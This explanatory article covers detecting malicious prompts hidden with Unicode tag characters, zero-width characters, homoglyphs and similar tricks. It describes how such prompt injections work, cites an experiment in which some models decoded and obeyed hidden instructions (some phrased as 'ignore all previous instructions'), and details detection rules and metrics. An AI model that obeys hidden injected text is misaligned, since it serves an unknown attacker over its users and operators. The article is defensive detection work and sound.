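# Detecting malicious prompts hidden with Unicode characters

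## How can Unicode hide a malicious prompt?

Unicode is the standard that computers use to store written text. It assigns each character a number, called a code point, written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal number. For example, the lowercase Latin letter a is U+0061. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), the draft release page for the newest version, gives a total of 172,848 characters. Some of these are normally invisible, and others look the same as a letter from a different alphabet. An attacker can use them to hide the content of a prompt (the text given to a language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude) from a human reader or a filter, while the model still receives it.

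### Screen, code points and tokens

The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its principles, distinguishes characters from their shapes, called glyphs. Unicode assigns numbers, called code points, only to characters. Fonts supply the glyphs, and a rendering program picks them when it displays the text. One glyph can stand for several code points, and what looks like a single character to a reader can be a sequence of code points in the file. The standard also doesn't guarantee that two programs will display the same text identically.

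The short word "send" is enough to show what can go wrong. All three versions below look the same in most fonts.

| Version of the word | On the screen | Code points in memory | Tokens (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | send | U+0073, U+0065, U+006E, U+0064 | "send" |
| Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin e | send | U+0073, U+0435, U+006E, U+0064 | "s", Cyrillic letter, "nd" |
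| Zero-width space after the e | send | U+0073, U+0065, U+200B, U+006E, U+0064 | "se", zero-width space, "nd" |

The last column concerns the language model. A program called a tokenizer cuts the stored text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are usually longer than a single letter, and the model receives their numbers rather than the shapes of the letters. Developers build the vocabulary from strings that occur often in a large body of text, so a common English word tends to have its own token. The two altered versions of "send" almost certainly don't, so the tokenizer splits them into shorter pieces, in many designs down to single bytes. The exact splits differ between tokenizers. The model may still treat either version as "send", even though a program that searches for the word's four code points will not find them.

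Unicode can also hide a whole message. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, links to a file that appears in the browser as a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A script that prints every code point shows twelve characters inside the brackets, which spell the blog's name. They are tag characters, from a block (U+E0000 to U+E007F) that is essentially an invisible copy of ASCII, the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted in the post, supposes that models can read tag characters because their training data contained some.

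Several readers of that post, however, saw a string of accented letters and boxes because, as one commenter worked out, their software had guessed the wrong byte encoding for the file. Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), a paper on marking documents with characters that nobody notices, tested all 235 code points from Unicode's "control" and "format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace in any of the three, though the paper warns that another browser or editor might show some of them. The test did not include variation selectors, which are also invisible, because Unicode classes them as combining marks.

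Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) explain in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that Unicode lets software hide characters so that a program can fall back silently when it does not support a certain control character, and ignoring the character is the simplest way to do this. They propose that programs should instead display the missing-glyph symbol when an invisible character appears where it cannot have a meaning, because such characters can be used in attacks, including "cross-prompt injection". The draft page for Unicode 18.0 lists new requirements for variation selectors, but it is not known how soon browsers and chat windows will follow them. Until they do, the text on screen is not a reliable guide to what a file contains.

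### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the place of a detector

Hidden characters can be used in two kinds of attack on a language model, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make the model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave. The text often arrives in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, but it can also enter when the user pastes a passage that contains invisible characters. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce output that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The two can overlap, but in a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user, who knows what the prompt contains and has no need to hide it from himself.

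*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes the usual defence as layers of software around the model that monitor and restrict its inputs and outputs. A detector is one such layer. It labels the input malicious or benign before the model acts on it, and the application then blocks the input, cleans it or lets it through. Giarrusso and colleagues are thinking of trained classifiers and specialised language models, but a one-line rule that rejects any text containing a certain code point is also a detector.

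Distorted spelling can help a jailbreak by keeping a filter from recognising a forbidden word and by weakening the model's own refusal. Refusals can weaken because safety training consists mostly of ordinary text and, as Giarrusso and colleagues argue following earlier work, a model may be more vulnerable the further a request is from its training examples. A detector that reads the text correctly therefore has some value even when the model it protects has had thorough safety training.

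The detector's position in the processing chain also matters. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer service that tracks attacks on the internet, describes a full-width accent character that some platforms convert into a plain quotation mark when they write text to a database. A filter that runs before this conversion checks a different string from the one the database stores. The example concerns attacks on databases, but prompt detectors can have the same problem, so they have to check the code points that the tokenizer will process.

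### The families a detector must know

Researchers had classified these tricks before prompts became the target. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) cites a 2022 list by Boucher and colleagues of attacks on language software in general: look-alike characters, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions. Deletions rely on old control codes such as backspace, and they deceive a reader only if the display executes the code. The following families matter most for prompts.

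| Family | Example | What a person sees | What software receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible: zero-width characters | U+200B, zero-width space | Nothing; the letters around it look untouched | Extra code points between or inside words |
| Invisible: tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Nothing | A second text, one code point for each hidden character |
| Invisible: variation selectors | U+FE0F | Usually nothing; sometimes a different style of the character before it | A visible character with one or more extra code points behind it |
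| Direction controls | U+202E, right-to-left override | Letters in a changed order | Letters in their stored order, plus the control |
| Homoglyphs | U+0435, a Cyrillic letter that looks like e | An ordinary word | A word with a letter from another script |
| Compatibility variants | U+FF41, full-width a; U+1D41A, mathematical bold a | Wide, bold or ornate letters, easy to read | Code points far from the ordinary alphabet |
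| Stacked combining marks | Many accents from U+0300 to U+036F on one letter | Letters under a clutter of marks, often still legible | One letter followed by a string of marks |

The invisible characters all have legitimate uses, for instance in Thai and Persian text or in emojis, so their presence alone doesn't prove that a prompt is malicious. A variation selector, perhaps the least familiar kind, follows a visible character and specifies a particular form of it. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that the selector has an effect only in combinations on the Consortium's published lists. In any other combination, the visible character looks the same as it would without the selector, but the selector stays in the text.

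The Unicode Consortium lists twelve direction controls, which exist because a paragraph may mix English with Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left. These characters change the order in which a program displays letters but not the order in which it stores them, so a person can see a line in a different order from the one a tokenizer processes. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson used them in Trojan Source to make program code look harmless to a human reviewer.

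Homoglyphs exist because Unicode treats letters of different scripts as different characters even when they look identical. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets, for example, each have their own code point for a capital letter that looks like A. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026) includes the Unicode Consortium's data on characters that people can mistake for one another. Unlike homoglyphs, compatibility variants have a corresponding ordinary letter recorded in Unicode, and a standard conversion called NFKC can turn them back into it. Combining marks are accents. A writer can put thirty of them on one letter, and each gives a tokenizer more text to split.

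### Hiding a message and breaking up a word

Attackers use these characters for two different purposes. One is to hide a whole message from people while keeping it readable to the model. The visible text may be a harmless recipe or an invoice, with the instruction beside it in invisible characters.

The other aim is to break up a word so that a filter does not recognise it but the reader still sees it. Spammers did this before anyone used it against chatbots. Microsoft (2021) described phishing emails in which invisible characters split keywords in the subject line or body. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a high-volume phishing campaign that used tag characters, which security researchers had already publicised as a way to smuggle instructions to models. The senders were not targeting a model. According to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*,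 they were splitting the word "funding", in 2.37 million messages each weekday at the campaign's height, and the campaign failed. ActiveCampaign, an email-marketing company, told ITPro (*Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*) that its moderation gives such messages the same verdict as their plain equivalents and treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious in itself. This is the company's account of its own test, and it did not include error rates.

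The two aims leave different traces. A hidden message needs many invisible characters, which tend to appear in long runs, while a broken word needs only one or two, scattered through text that otherwise reads normally. If a program deletes every invisible character, the broken word becomes whole again and an ordinary keyword filter can catch it. The hidden message disappears, which protects the model but also removes the evidence that anybody sent one, unless the program counted the characters first.

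Homoglyphs, full-width letters and stacked marks can help text evade a filter, but they can't hide it from people because it stays visible on the screen. Tag characters and other invisible characters can serve either purpose. If a detector reports only "tag characters present", an operator can't tell whether someone tried to command the model or to get a spam word past a mail filter.

### Can models act on text that nobody sees?

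A hidden message is only dangerous if the model acts on it. Demonstrations from 2024 suggested that models might, but didn't show how often this happens. Language Log relays two of them. In one, invisible text in a pasted passage caused ChatGPT to call its image generator. In the other, Rehberger got private data out of Microsoft's Copilot assistant through a flaw that Microsoft later fixed.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow invisible instructions. Graves added one to each of thirty trivia questions, telling the model to reply with a particular word other than the correct answer. He counted the model as complying if its output contained only the hidden word. He encoded the instructions either in zero-width characters, which work as a binary code, or in tag characters. He also varied how much help the model got. At the lowest level, it got no hint that anything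 was hidden. At the next, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) named the code points. At the highest, the system prompt gave the complete decoding rules, and the hidden instruction was either worded neutrally or began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. He tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic under all these conditions, both with and without a tool for running Python code, which produced 8,308 graded outputs.

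| Model | Complied, without tools | Complied, with tools | Zero-width characters, both conditions | Tag characters, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

The tool made the largest difference. Without it the models rarely complied, and with it four of the five did so in a fifth to nearly three quarters of cases. The transcripts show why: the models that complied had typically written a few lines of Python to turn the invisible characters back into letters. They did not need to read the hidden text straight from the tokens. (A ranking further on in the paper gives lower figures under the label "tools ON", 47.4% for Sonnet for example. Those look like averages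 over both conditions.)

The two companies' models also differed in which characters they could use. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69 to 70% of the neutrally worded instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of those in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves describes this as a preference of each provider, which is a little too simple, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with zero-width characters. He suspects that the tokenizers cause the difference, though he did not inspect them. This is plausible even when Python does the decoding, because the model must first copy the characters intact into its code. Developers of detectors therefore can't assume that results for one family of characters hold for the others. A developer who tested only tag characters against GPT-5.2 would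 conclude that there is no problem.

The wording of the hidden instruction had no consistent effect on compliance. Ordering the model to ignore previous instructions, instead of asking politely, lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet 4. A detector that decodes hidden text and then searches for common prompt-injection phrases would miss the polite instructions, which worked better on two of the models.

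The experiment provides much less evidence about real attacks. The high compliance rates all come from conditions in which the system prompt told the model about the hidden characters, and an attacker who controls only a web page or an email cannot edit the system prompt. With no hint and no tool, compliance never exceeded 1.1%, and with the tool alone it ranged from 0 to 11%. The rates with hints measure the models' ability to follow hidden instructions, so the rates without hints come closer to what a stranger's document could do. Even those rates come from single exchanges with no detector, in which complying meant giving a harmless wrong answer to a trivia question. Graves tested no open-weight models, and both companies have since released newer models.

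This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* that several leading models read tag characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. The claim comes from the 2024 demonstrations. Perhaps the companies have since trained their models not to do this, or perhaps the demonstrations included only the cases that worked. Nobody seems to have run the old and new tests on the same models.

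Records of real attacks also do not show how common invisible characters are in attacks on language models. MITRE, an American research organisation, added an entry on invisible Unicode to its widely used catalogue of attack techniques in April 2026. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) mentions prompt injections hidden in emails and documents, but the only case of use it lists is GlassWorm, malware that hid its program code from people working in code editors. On this evidence, invisible characters are common in spam and established in malware, but a developer who builds a detector for malicious prompts cannot know how many attacks to expect.

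### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can miss a malicious input or flag a harmless one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. In this invented example, a detector sorts 200 inputs, 20 of them malicious, as follows:

| | Detector flags the input | Detector passes the input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious input | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign input | 9 | 171 | 180 |

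The miss rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector passes, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Some authors call it the false negative rate, and many report its complement, recall, which is 80% here. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, here 16 of 25, or 64%.

Accuracy would be 187 correct labels out of 200, or 93.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a program would score by passing everything.

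Unlike the other two rates, precision also depends on how rare attacks are. With 1,800 benign inputs instead of 180 and the same false positive rate, the same detector would raise 90 false alarms alongside the same 16 hits, and its precision would drop to 15%. A precision figure from a test set in which half the prompts are attacks is therefore of little use to an operator whose mailbox receives one attack in every ten thousand messages.

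Many detectors compute a score and flag an input when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. Raising the threshold in the example might leave 12 hits and 2 false alarms. The false positive rate would fall to about 1% and precision would rise to 86%, but the miss rate would double to 40%. The miss rates of two detectors are comparable only if they are measured at the same false positive rate, which published results often omit.

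For obfuscated prompts, an overall miss rate can also hide a detector's complete failure on one type of obfuscation. If 16 of the 20 malicious inputs had used tag characters and 4 had used homoglyphs, the detector in the table could have caught all 16 tag-character inputs and missed all 4 homoglyph inputs, and its miss rate would still be 20%.

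## Can simple rules catch invisible characters?

The simplest detector for hidden text compares every code point in a message with a list of suspicious ones. It needs no training data, and an operator can always see why it flagged a message. But most invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Hardly anyone sends a tag character in an email except as part of a flag emoji, so a rule for tag characters can be short. But Persian writers use an invisible non-joiner in everyday words, so a rule that flagged every non-joiner would flag a large share of Persian text.

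### The rule, step by step

A code-point rule that allows for innocent uses has four steps:

1. Take the text in the form in which the tokenizer will receive it, before any program cleans it.
2. Go through it one code point at a time and mark each one that falls in a listed range.
3. Look at the neighbours of each marked character. If they form a permitted sequence with it, such as a flag emoji, remove the mark.
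4. Count the characters that are still marked, and record their kind, their positions and the longest unbroken run.

Suppose a short message contains the flag of Wales, a Persian word with one non-joiner, and the word "funding" with an invisible tag character after the first n. The second step marks eight characters: six in the flag, one in the Persian word and one in "funding". The third step clears the seven harmless ones, so the program reports only the stray tag character between two Latin letters.

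The positions and runs of the stray characters help an operator tell a hidden message from a broken word. If they are tag characters, the program can also decode them by subtracting hexadecimal E0000 from each code point, which gives the ordinary character it copies. For example, U+E0053 becomes U+0053, a capital S. The operator can then read the hidden text instead of guessing at it from a count.

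The scan has to come before any cleaning, because deletion removes the evidence and other kinds of cleaning cause false alarms. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026), the specification for emojis, gives the example of a circled capital M followed by a variation selector, which is a permitted pair. Many programs convert text to lower case before they analyse it, which replaces the capital with a circled small m. The small m has no permitted pair with that selector, so a harmless emoji now looks like an anomaly. A program that strips emojis could similarly remove the visible part of a flag and leave its tag characters behind.

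Text, however, has to be decoded before it is scanned. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, the 2025 paper that found 130 invisible control and format characters, also tested whether they survive on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. All 130 survived on all four sites, but Reddit converted or escaped all of them and LinkedIn did so with 105. An escape is a string of visible characters that stands for another character. In the source of a web page, for instance, `&#x200B;` stands for a zero-width space. A scan of the undecoded source finds only ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. The researchers also put the same characters in a PDF and, when they extracted the text, recovered 20 with one font and 2 with another. A scan of the original file can therefore give a different result from a scan of the extracted text, and the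 one that matters is the scan of the text that goes to the model.

### Which characters belong on the list?

A developer might begin with the best-known invisible characters: the zero-width space, the joiner and non-joiner, the word joiner and the byte order mark (U+FEFF, which programs put at the start of some files). These five are less than 4% of the 130 characters that left no visible trace in the 2025 test. The same researchers rebuilt six published pipelines that clean text for training language models. Five removed none of the 130 characters. The sixth, from a dataset called the Pile, removed seven: the byte order mark and six old formatting codes, U+206A to U+206F. Nobody designed these pipelines to stop attacks, but the results show how little a short list of individual characters covers.

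The task is easier than the figure of 130 suggests, though. The tag block's 97 assigned characters are all in the "format" category, so they probably make up about three quarters of the total, and a rule can cover them with a single range. The other thirty or so are scattered through the standard and probably include obscure characters, such as the invisible controls that mark beams and slurs in musical notation.

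The test also left out invisible characters from other Unicode categories, including the 256 variation selectors in the two main ranges. The Unicode Consortium classes the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) as a combining mark, and the Hangul filler (U+3164), a blank used with Korean letters, as a letter. A rule that checks only for "control" and "format" characters misses all of these.

A better starting point is Unicode's Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property, which covers characters that a program should leave invisible if it doesn't support them. These include tag characters, variation selectors, joiners, direction controls and both of the oddities above. The property also covers some code points reserved for future characters of this sort. It does not cover old control codes such as backspace, so a developer has to add those separately, with exceptions for tabs and line breaks.

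A longer list catches more invisible characters but also flags more harmless text. For example, the property includes the soft hyphen (U+00AD), which marks where a word may break at the end of a line and is common on web pages. A more complete list therefore makes the rule depend more on its third step, the check for permitted sequences.

### Working through the flag of Wales

Tag characters show how such a check works, because their only common legitimate use is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. The Unicode Consortium originally meant them for labelling the language of a text, which it now strongly discourages, and repurposed them for these flags in 2017. Most flag emojis consist of a two-letter country code written in special visible letters. Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* explains that the UK's nations couldn't have such flags because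 the international standard for country codes treats the UK as a single entity. Tag characters instead attach a longer code to a plain black flag.

The flag of Wales consists of seven code points:

| Position | Code point | Character | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1F3F4 | Black flag | Visible base |
| 2 | U+E0067 | Tag small letter g | Country code, first letter |
| 3 | U+E0062 | Tag small letter b | Country code, second letter |
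| 4 | U+E0077 | Tag small letter w | Code for Wales, first letter |
| 5 | U+E006C | Tag small letter l | Code for Wales, second letter |
| 6 | U+E0073 | Tag small letter s | Code for Wales, third letter |
| 7 | U+E007F | Cancel tag | End of the sequence |

Subtracting E0000 from the code points of the five tag letters gives "gbwls". A phone that supports the sequence shows the Welsh flag in place of all seven characters, but software that doesn't support tag characters shows only the black flag. The flags of England and Scotland use the same structure with the codes "gbeng" and "gbsct".

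The resulting rule accepts a tag character only if it belongs to a sequence of seven consecutive code points that begins with U+1F3F4 (black flag), continues with the tag letters for "gbeng", "gbsct" or "gbwls", and ends with U+E007F (cancel tag). It flags every other tag character. In the altered word "funding", the stray character comes after the letter n, with no black flag before it and no cancel tag after it, so the rule flags it.

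The exemption must apply only to the seven code points of the Welsh flag, because a program that exempted the whole message would also pass any text hidden elsewhere in it.

The Unicode Consortium defines more flag sequences than the three British ones. Its specification distinguishes sequences that are well-formed, those that are also valid, and those that it recommends for general use. A well-formed sequence is any emoji followed by one or more tag characters and a cancel tag. A valid flag sequence must start with the black flag, contain the code of a real region in lowercase letters or digits, and be no longer than 32 code points in total. The Consortium recommends only the three British flags. Most of the examples below come from the specification.

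| Sequence | Well-formed | Valid | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black flag, "gbwls", cancel tag (Wales) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black flag, "usca", cancel tag (California) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black flag, "uksct", cancel tag (there is no region "uk") | Yes | No | No |
| Man emoji, "usca", cancel tag | Yes | No | No |
| Letter A, "usca", cancel tag | No | No | No |
| Black flag, "usca", no cancel tag | No | No | No |
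| "fun", tag space, "ding" | No | No | No |

A detector that checks only whether a sequence is well-formed has a serious gap, because the definition doesn't limit what the tag characters spell or how many there are. Adding the limit of 32 code points still leaves room for 30 hidden characters. Checking the code against the list of real regions closes the gap almost completely, but the developer has to keep that list up to date. Accepting only the three recommended flags is simpler. It produces a false alarm if somebody sends the flag of California, but this should be rare because the Unicode Consortium does not expect software makers to support more than a small number of these flags.

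### Joiners, selectors and direction marks

The other invisible characters have far more legitimate uses, and a rule can check them less precisely.

| Character | Ordinary use | What a rule can check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner, U+200D | Combined emojis; letter shapes in Indic scripts | An emoji on both sides, or a suitable Indic letter and sign before it |
| Zero-width non-joiner, U+200C | Persian spelling; letter shapes in Indic scripts | Letters on both sides that would otherwise connect or merge |
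| Zero-width space, U+200B | Possible line breaks in Thai, Khmer and other scripts without spaces | Neighbouring letters from such a script |
| Variation selectors | Emoji style; variants of Chinese characters; Mongolian letters | Whether the pair is on one of the Consortium's lists |
| Direction marks and controls | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with text that runs left to right | Right-to-left letters nearby; an end for every control that needs one |

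In emojis, the joiner marks characters that a program should draw as one picture. The emoji for a family of two adults and two children consists of four person emojis with three joiners between them. A program without a picture for this family ignores the joiners and shows four separate people. A rule could compare each combination with the Consortium's list of recommended ones, but the list is long (108 entries just for emojis that face a particular way), and a detector with an outdated list might flag new emojis. A rule that checks for an emoji on both sides of each joiner is less strict but needs less maintenance.

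Persian and Indic scripts are harder to handle with simple rules because their ordinary spelling uses invisible characters. Persian letters normally connect, as in handwriting, and a writer inserts a non-joiner to keep two of them apart without adding a space. The prefix "mi-", found in many Persian verb forms, is usually followed by a non-joiner. Iran's national character standard calls this character a "pseudo space". In Indic scripts, a joiner or non-joiner can follow a consonant and a virama, the sign that removes the consonant's vowel, to control whether the consonant merges with the next one. The Unicode Consortium warns that filtering out every joiner in these scripts may remove distinctions that matter to the reader.

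Designers of programming languages have already faced this problem, because programmers may want to name variables in Sinhala or Persian. According to the Python Software Foundation's *Zwj and Zwnj As Identifiers*, Unicode recommends allowing joiners in such names in only three contexts. One is a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, and the other two involve a joiner or non-joiner after a virama. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Identifier and Pattern Syntax* (2023) illustrates the contexts with Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala words. A detector can use the same three contexts, since Unicode publishes data on how each letter connects.

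The three contexts don't cover every legitimate use in ordinary prose. A textbook on the Arabic script may put a joiner next to a single letter to show its connected form. A German typesetter may put a non-joiner between two Latin letters to stop them from merging where the parts of a compound word meet. A rule based on the three contexts would flag both.

Long runs of invisible characters are better evidence of a hidden message than misplaced single joiners. The longest run in the Consortium's discussion of joiners has three characters, in an unusual case where a writer wants two letters to connect without merging. A message hidden in zero-width characters needs several of them for every letter, because each carries only a small part of that letter's code. A rule that flags runs of four or more should therefore catch a message hidden in one continuous block and flag very little ordinary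 writing, although none of these sources has measured its detection or false-positive rate.

A program can check variation selectors more strictly. The Consortium keeps three lists of permitted pairs of a character and a selector: one for emojis, one for variants of Chinese characters, and one for other cases such as Mongolian letters. The first character of a pair can't be another selector, so a program can treat any second selector in a row as an anomaly without looking it up. It needs to be more tolerant of single selectors, because some older messages contain selectors after emojis where the current rules no longer allow them, and the lower-case conversion described above can turn a permitted pair into one that isn't on any list.

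Three of the twelve direction controls are simple marks that set the direction of ambiguous text. The other nine work in pairs, and a rule can check that each opening control has a closing one. But an unpaired control is weak evidence of an attack. As the Unicode Consortium points out, people often separate the pairs when they cut, copy or delete text, and most software does not repair them. A control in a message without any Arabic, Hebrew or other right-to-left letters is more suspicious, though it could still be left over from text the sender copied.

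### Microsoft's email study

Microsoft's account of the "funding" emails, published in September 2026, is the best evidence on how a code-point rule works outside a laboratory. Its researchers were developing protection against prompt injection in email and wanted to find messages with instructions hidden for an AI system, not spam. They wrote a "hunting signature", a rule that searches the mail passing through Microsoft's filters and reports matches.

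The first version matched any code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F, without checking for permitted sequences. It repeatedly caught legitimate messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, so the researchers excluded those three flags. Microsoft does not say whether they excluded only the flag's own characters or the whole message that contained it.

Most of the remaining hits were harmless too. Some came from email-security gateways and mailbox providers, whose systems apparently left tag characters in messages. Others came from security and AI researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages. The signature was still useful to Microsoft because the number of hits was stable enough to serve as a baseline. A sudden rise would show that someone had started using the technique on a large scale.

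On 9 February 2026, the signature fired on more than 1.3 million messages, about 62 times the roughly 21,000 it had flagged the day before. The researchers found no instructions to an AI in a sample of the flagged messages. Senders with names that suggested business loans had inserted a single tag space into words such as "funding". About 150 domains sent most of the messages, and finance-themed domains accounted for roughly 96% of everything the signature flagged.

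Some of the figures conflict. A caption in the same post describes a "low-thousands" baseline through 8 February, which does not fit 21,000 messages on that day. Perhaps the campaign's first emails went out late on the 8th, or the chart and the text count slightly different things. The caption also describes a roughly hundredfold rise, which fits a baseline of 21,000 better than one of two or three thousand. The Next Web noticed another apparent conflict, between peak dates of 11 and 26 February. This one probably doesn't matter, because the earlier date comes from a chart that covers only the weeks before and after the start. These conflicts don't cast doubt on the jump itself, but the normal level of hits is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

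The high volumes lasted for about three months, with almost no messages at weekends, and dropped sharply after 15 May. The senders' campaign had begun before they adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them. However well a code-point rule caught the messages with tag characters, it would have missed all of the earlier and later ones.

Parts of Microsoft's filter that did not depend on the tag characters flagged more than 99% of the messages. These parts include sender and link reputation checks and trained spam classifiers, and the filter can also read a message as an image. The rule therefore did little to help the filter stop these particular emails, and was useful mainly because it showed the researchers that the campaign existed.

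### How much does a stray character prove?

Microsoft concludes that tag characters are so rare in normal email that their presence is a "high-confidence signal". This is broadly right for email, but the study supports it better for a large number of messages than for a single one. Before 9 February, a message that the signature flagged was most likely harmless. A few days later, with the same rule but more attackers, a flagged message almost certainly belonged to the loan campaign. For a precise rule, Microsoft advises combining the tag characters with the pattern of finance-themed sender names, and using details of the sending servers as further support.

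The study doesn't provide enough data to calculate a false positive rate, because Microsoft doesn't give the total number of messages it scanned. Nor can the miss rate be calculated, because the signature counted only messages with tag characters. It would miss an instruction hidden in zero-width characters or a keyword broken up with look-alike letters. The study also doesn't show how common prompt injection is in email. Microsoft found none in its sample, but it doesn't say how many messages it examined, and it could easily have missed a few attacks among more than a million loan offers.

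The 99% figure is also hard to apply to a chatbot. It is Microsoft's account of its own product, and much of the protection came from information that accompanies every email, such as the sender's domain and server. Text pasted into a chat window has no sender to check, so the developer of a prompt detector may have little except the text itself. A code-point rule could contribute more there than it did in Microsoft's filter, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

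The strength of a stray character as evidence of an attack depends mostly on how rare it is in harmless text. A tag character outside the three flags has almost no innocent explanation in an ordinary user's prompt, so a detector can reasonably treat even one as suspicious. The main exceptions, which Microsoft found, are automatic systems that leave such characters behind and researchers who study them. An operator whose users include security researchers might prefer to remove the characters and record the event instead of blocking the message.

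A joiner alone is weak evidence of a hidden prompt. A detector that flagged every joiner would flag family emojis, Persian verbs and much Sinhala text, and the false alarms would mostly affect people who write in those languages. An operator who tested it only on English prompts might never notice the problem. In principle, a permitted-sequence check removes most of these false alarms, but estimating fairly how many remain would require a large sample of benign text in each language, including old and badly copied text.

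A detector that is strict about tag characters and lenient about joiners would be weaker against the encoding that GPT-5.2 followed more often. In Graves's experiment, GPT-5.2 with a programming tool followed many instructions hidden in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Flagging long runs of zero-width characters solves most of this problem if the sender puts the message in one block. If the sender spreads the characters out, the detector can count how many fail the permitted-sequence check across the whole text. For example, a dozen non-joiners between Latin letters in a short English email are unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

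A single zero-width non-joiner inside an English word may come from a spammer breaking up a keyword, from a typesetter, or from text copied from a web page. The code points are the same in each case, so a rule based only on code points can't tell them apart.

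## How are look-alike letters recognised?

A list of suspicious code points works fairly well for tag characters but not for homoglyphs. The Cyrillic letter U+0435 is suspicious in the middle of an English word but is one of the most common letters in Russian. A detector therefore has to consider the letters around it, or compare the whole word with the word it resembles. Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026, version 18.0.0), provides data and procedures for both approaches.

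### The confusables table and the skeleton

The confusables table gives a "prototype" for each character that people could mistake for another. For example, the Cyrillic letter U+0441 and the Coptic letter U+2CA5 both have the Latin letter c as their prototype. A prototype can also be a sequence, such as o followed by e for the ligature œ. A character without an entry is its own prototype. The developer paultendo writes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that a version of the table older than 18.0 contains about 6,565 characters.

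A program uses the table to compute a word's "skeleton":

1. Put the characters in the order in which a screen would display them. This changes nothing in a word without right-to-left letters or direction controls.
2. Split each accented letter into a plain letter and separate accents, using a standard conversion called NFD.
3. Delete every character with the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property, which covers most invisible characters.
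4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
5. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical.

The word "send" can be written with the Cyrillic U+0435 in place of the Latin e. This version has no right-to-left letters, accents or invisible characters, so the first three steps don't change it. In the fourth step, s, n and d stay the same and U+0435 becomes U+0065, the Latin e. The skeleton is therefore "send" in Latin letters. The ordinary word has the same skeleton, so the two are confusable. The version of "send" containing a zero-width space also has this skeleton, because the third step deletes the space.

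The procedure requires known words for comparison. A website can compare a new user name with its registered names, but the developer of a prompt detector has to supply a list of words, such as the keywords of an existing filter, and compute their skeletons in advance. If a word in a message has the same skeleton as a listed word but different code points, the detector flags it. The list also needs capitalised forms, since "Send" and "send" have different skeletons. The developer has to recompute the skeletons after each Unicode update because the Unicode Consortium sometimes changes a character's prototype.

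The comparison can flag harmless words. The Consortium treats confusability as transitive, so if A looks like B and B looks like C, A counts as confusable with C even if nobody would mix them up. Hadley and Pournader acknowledge that this makes the test too inclusive in some cases. One of their examples is the Turkish dotless i, which shares a prototype with the ordinary i because the two look the same under an accent. The test therefore treats the Turkish words "kır" (countryside) and "kir" (dirt) as confusable, although a Turkish writer who uses one is not disguising the other.

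The table also has gaps. Volunteers and font-comparison programs collected candidate pairs, and the Consortium removed those that always look different at common sizes in common fonts. The work concentrated on characters that the Consortium allows in names such as web addresses, but a prompt can contain any character. The table also can't match one sequence of characters with another. For example, it doesn't connect two spellings of the Tamil word "shri" that look identical on some common platforms.

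In another post, *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo tried to measure the gaps in the table by drawing characters and scoring how similar the images were. Of 426,509 pairs not in the table, 793 scored at least 0.7, the threshold for a likely look-alike. But in an earlier test of the Consortium's own list, only 3.5% of pairs had reached that score. Paultendo's measure evidently differs greatly from the Consortium's judgement, so 793 is at best a rough estimate.

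### Mixed scripts and restriction levels

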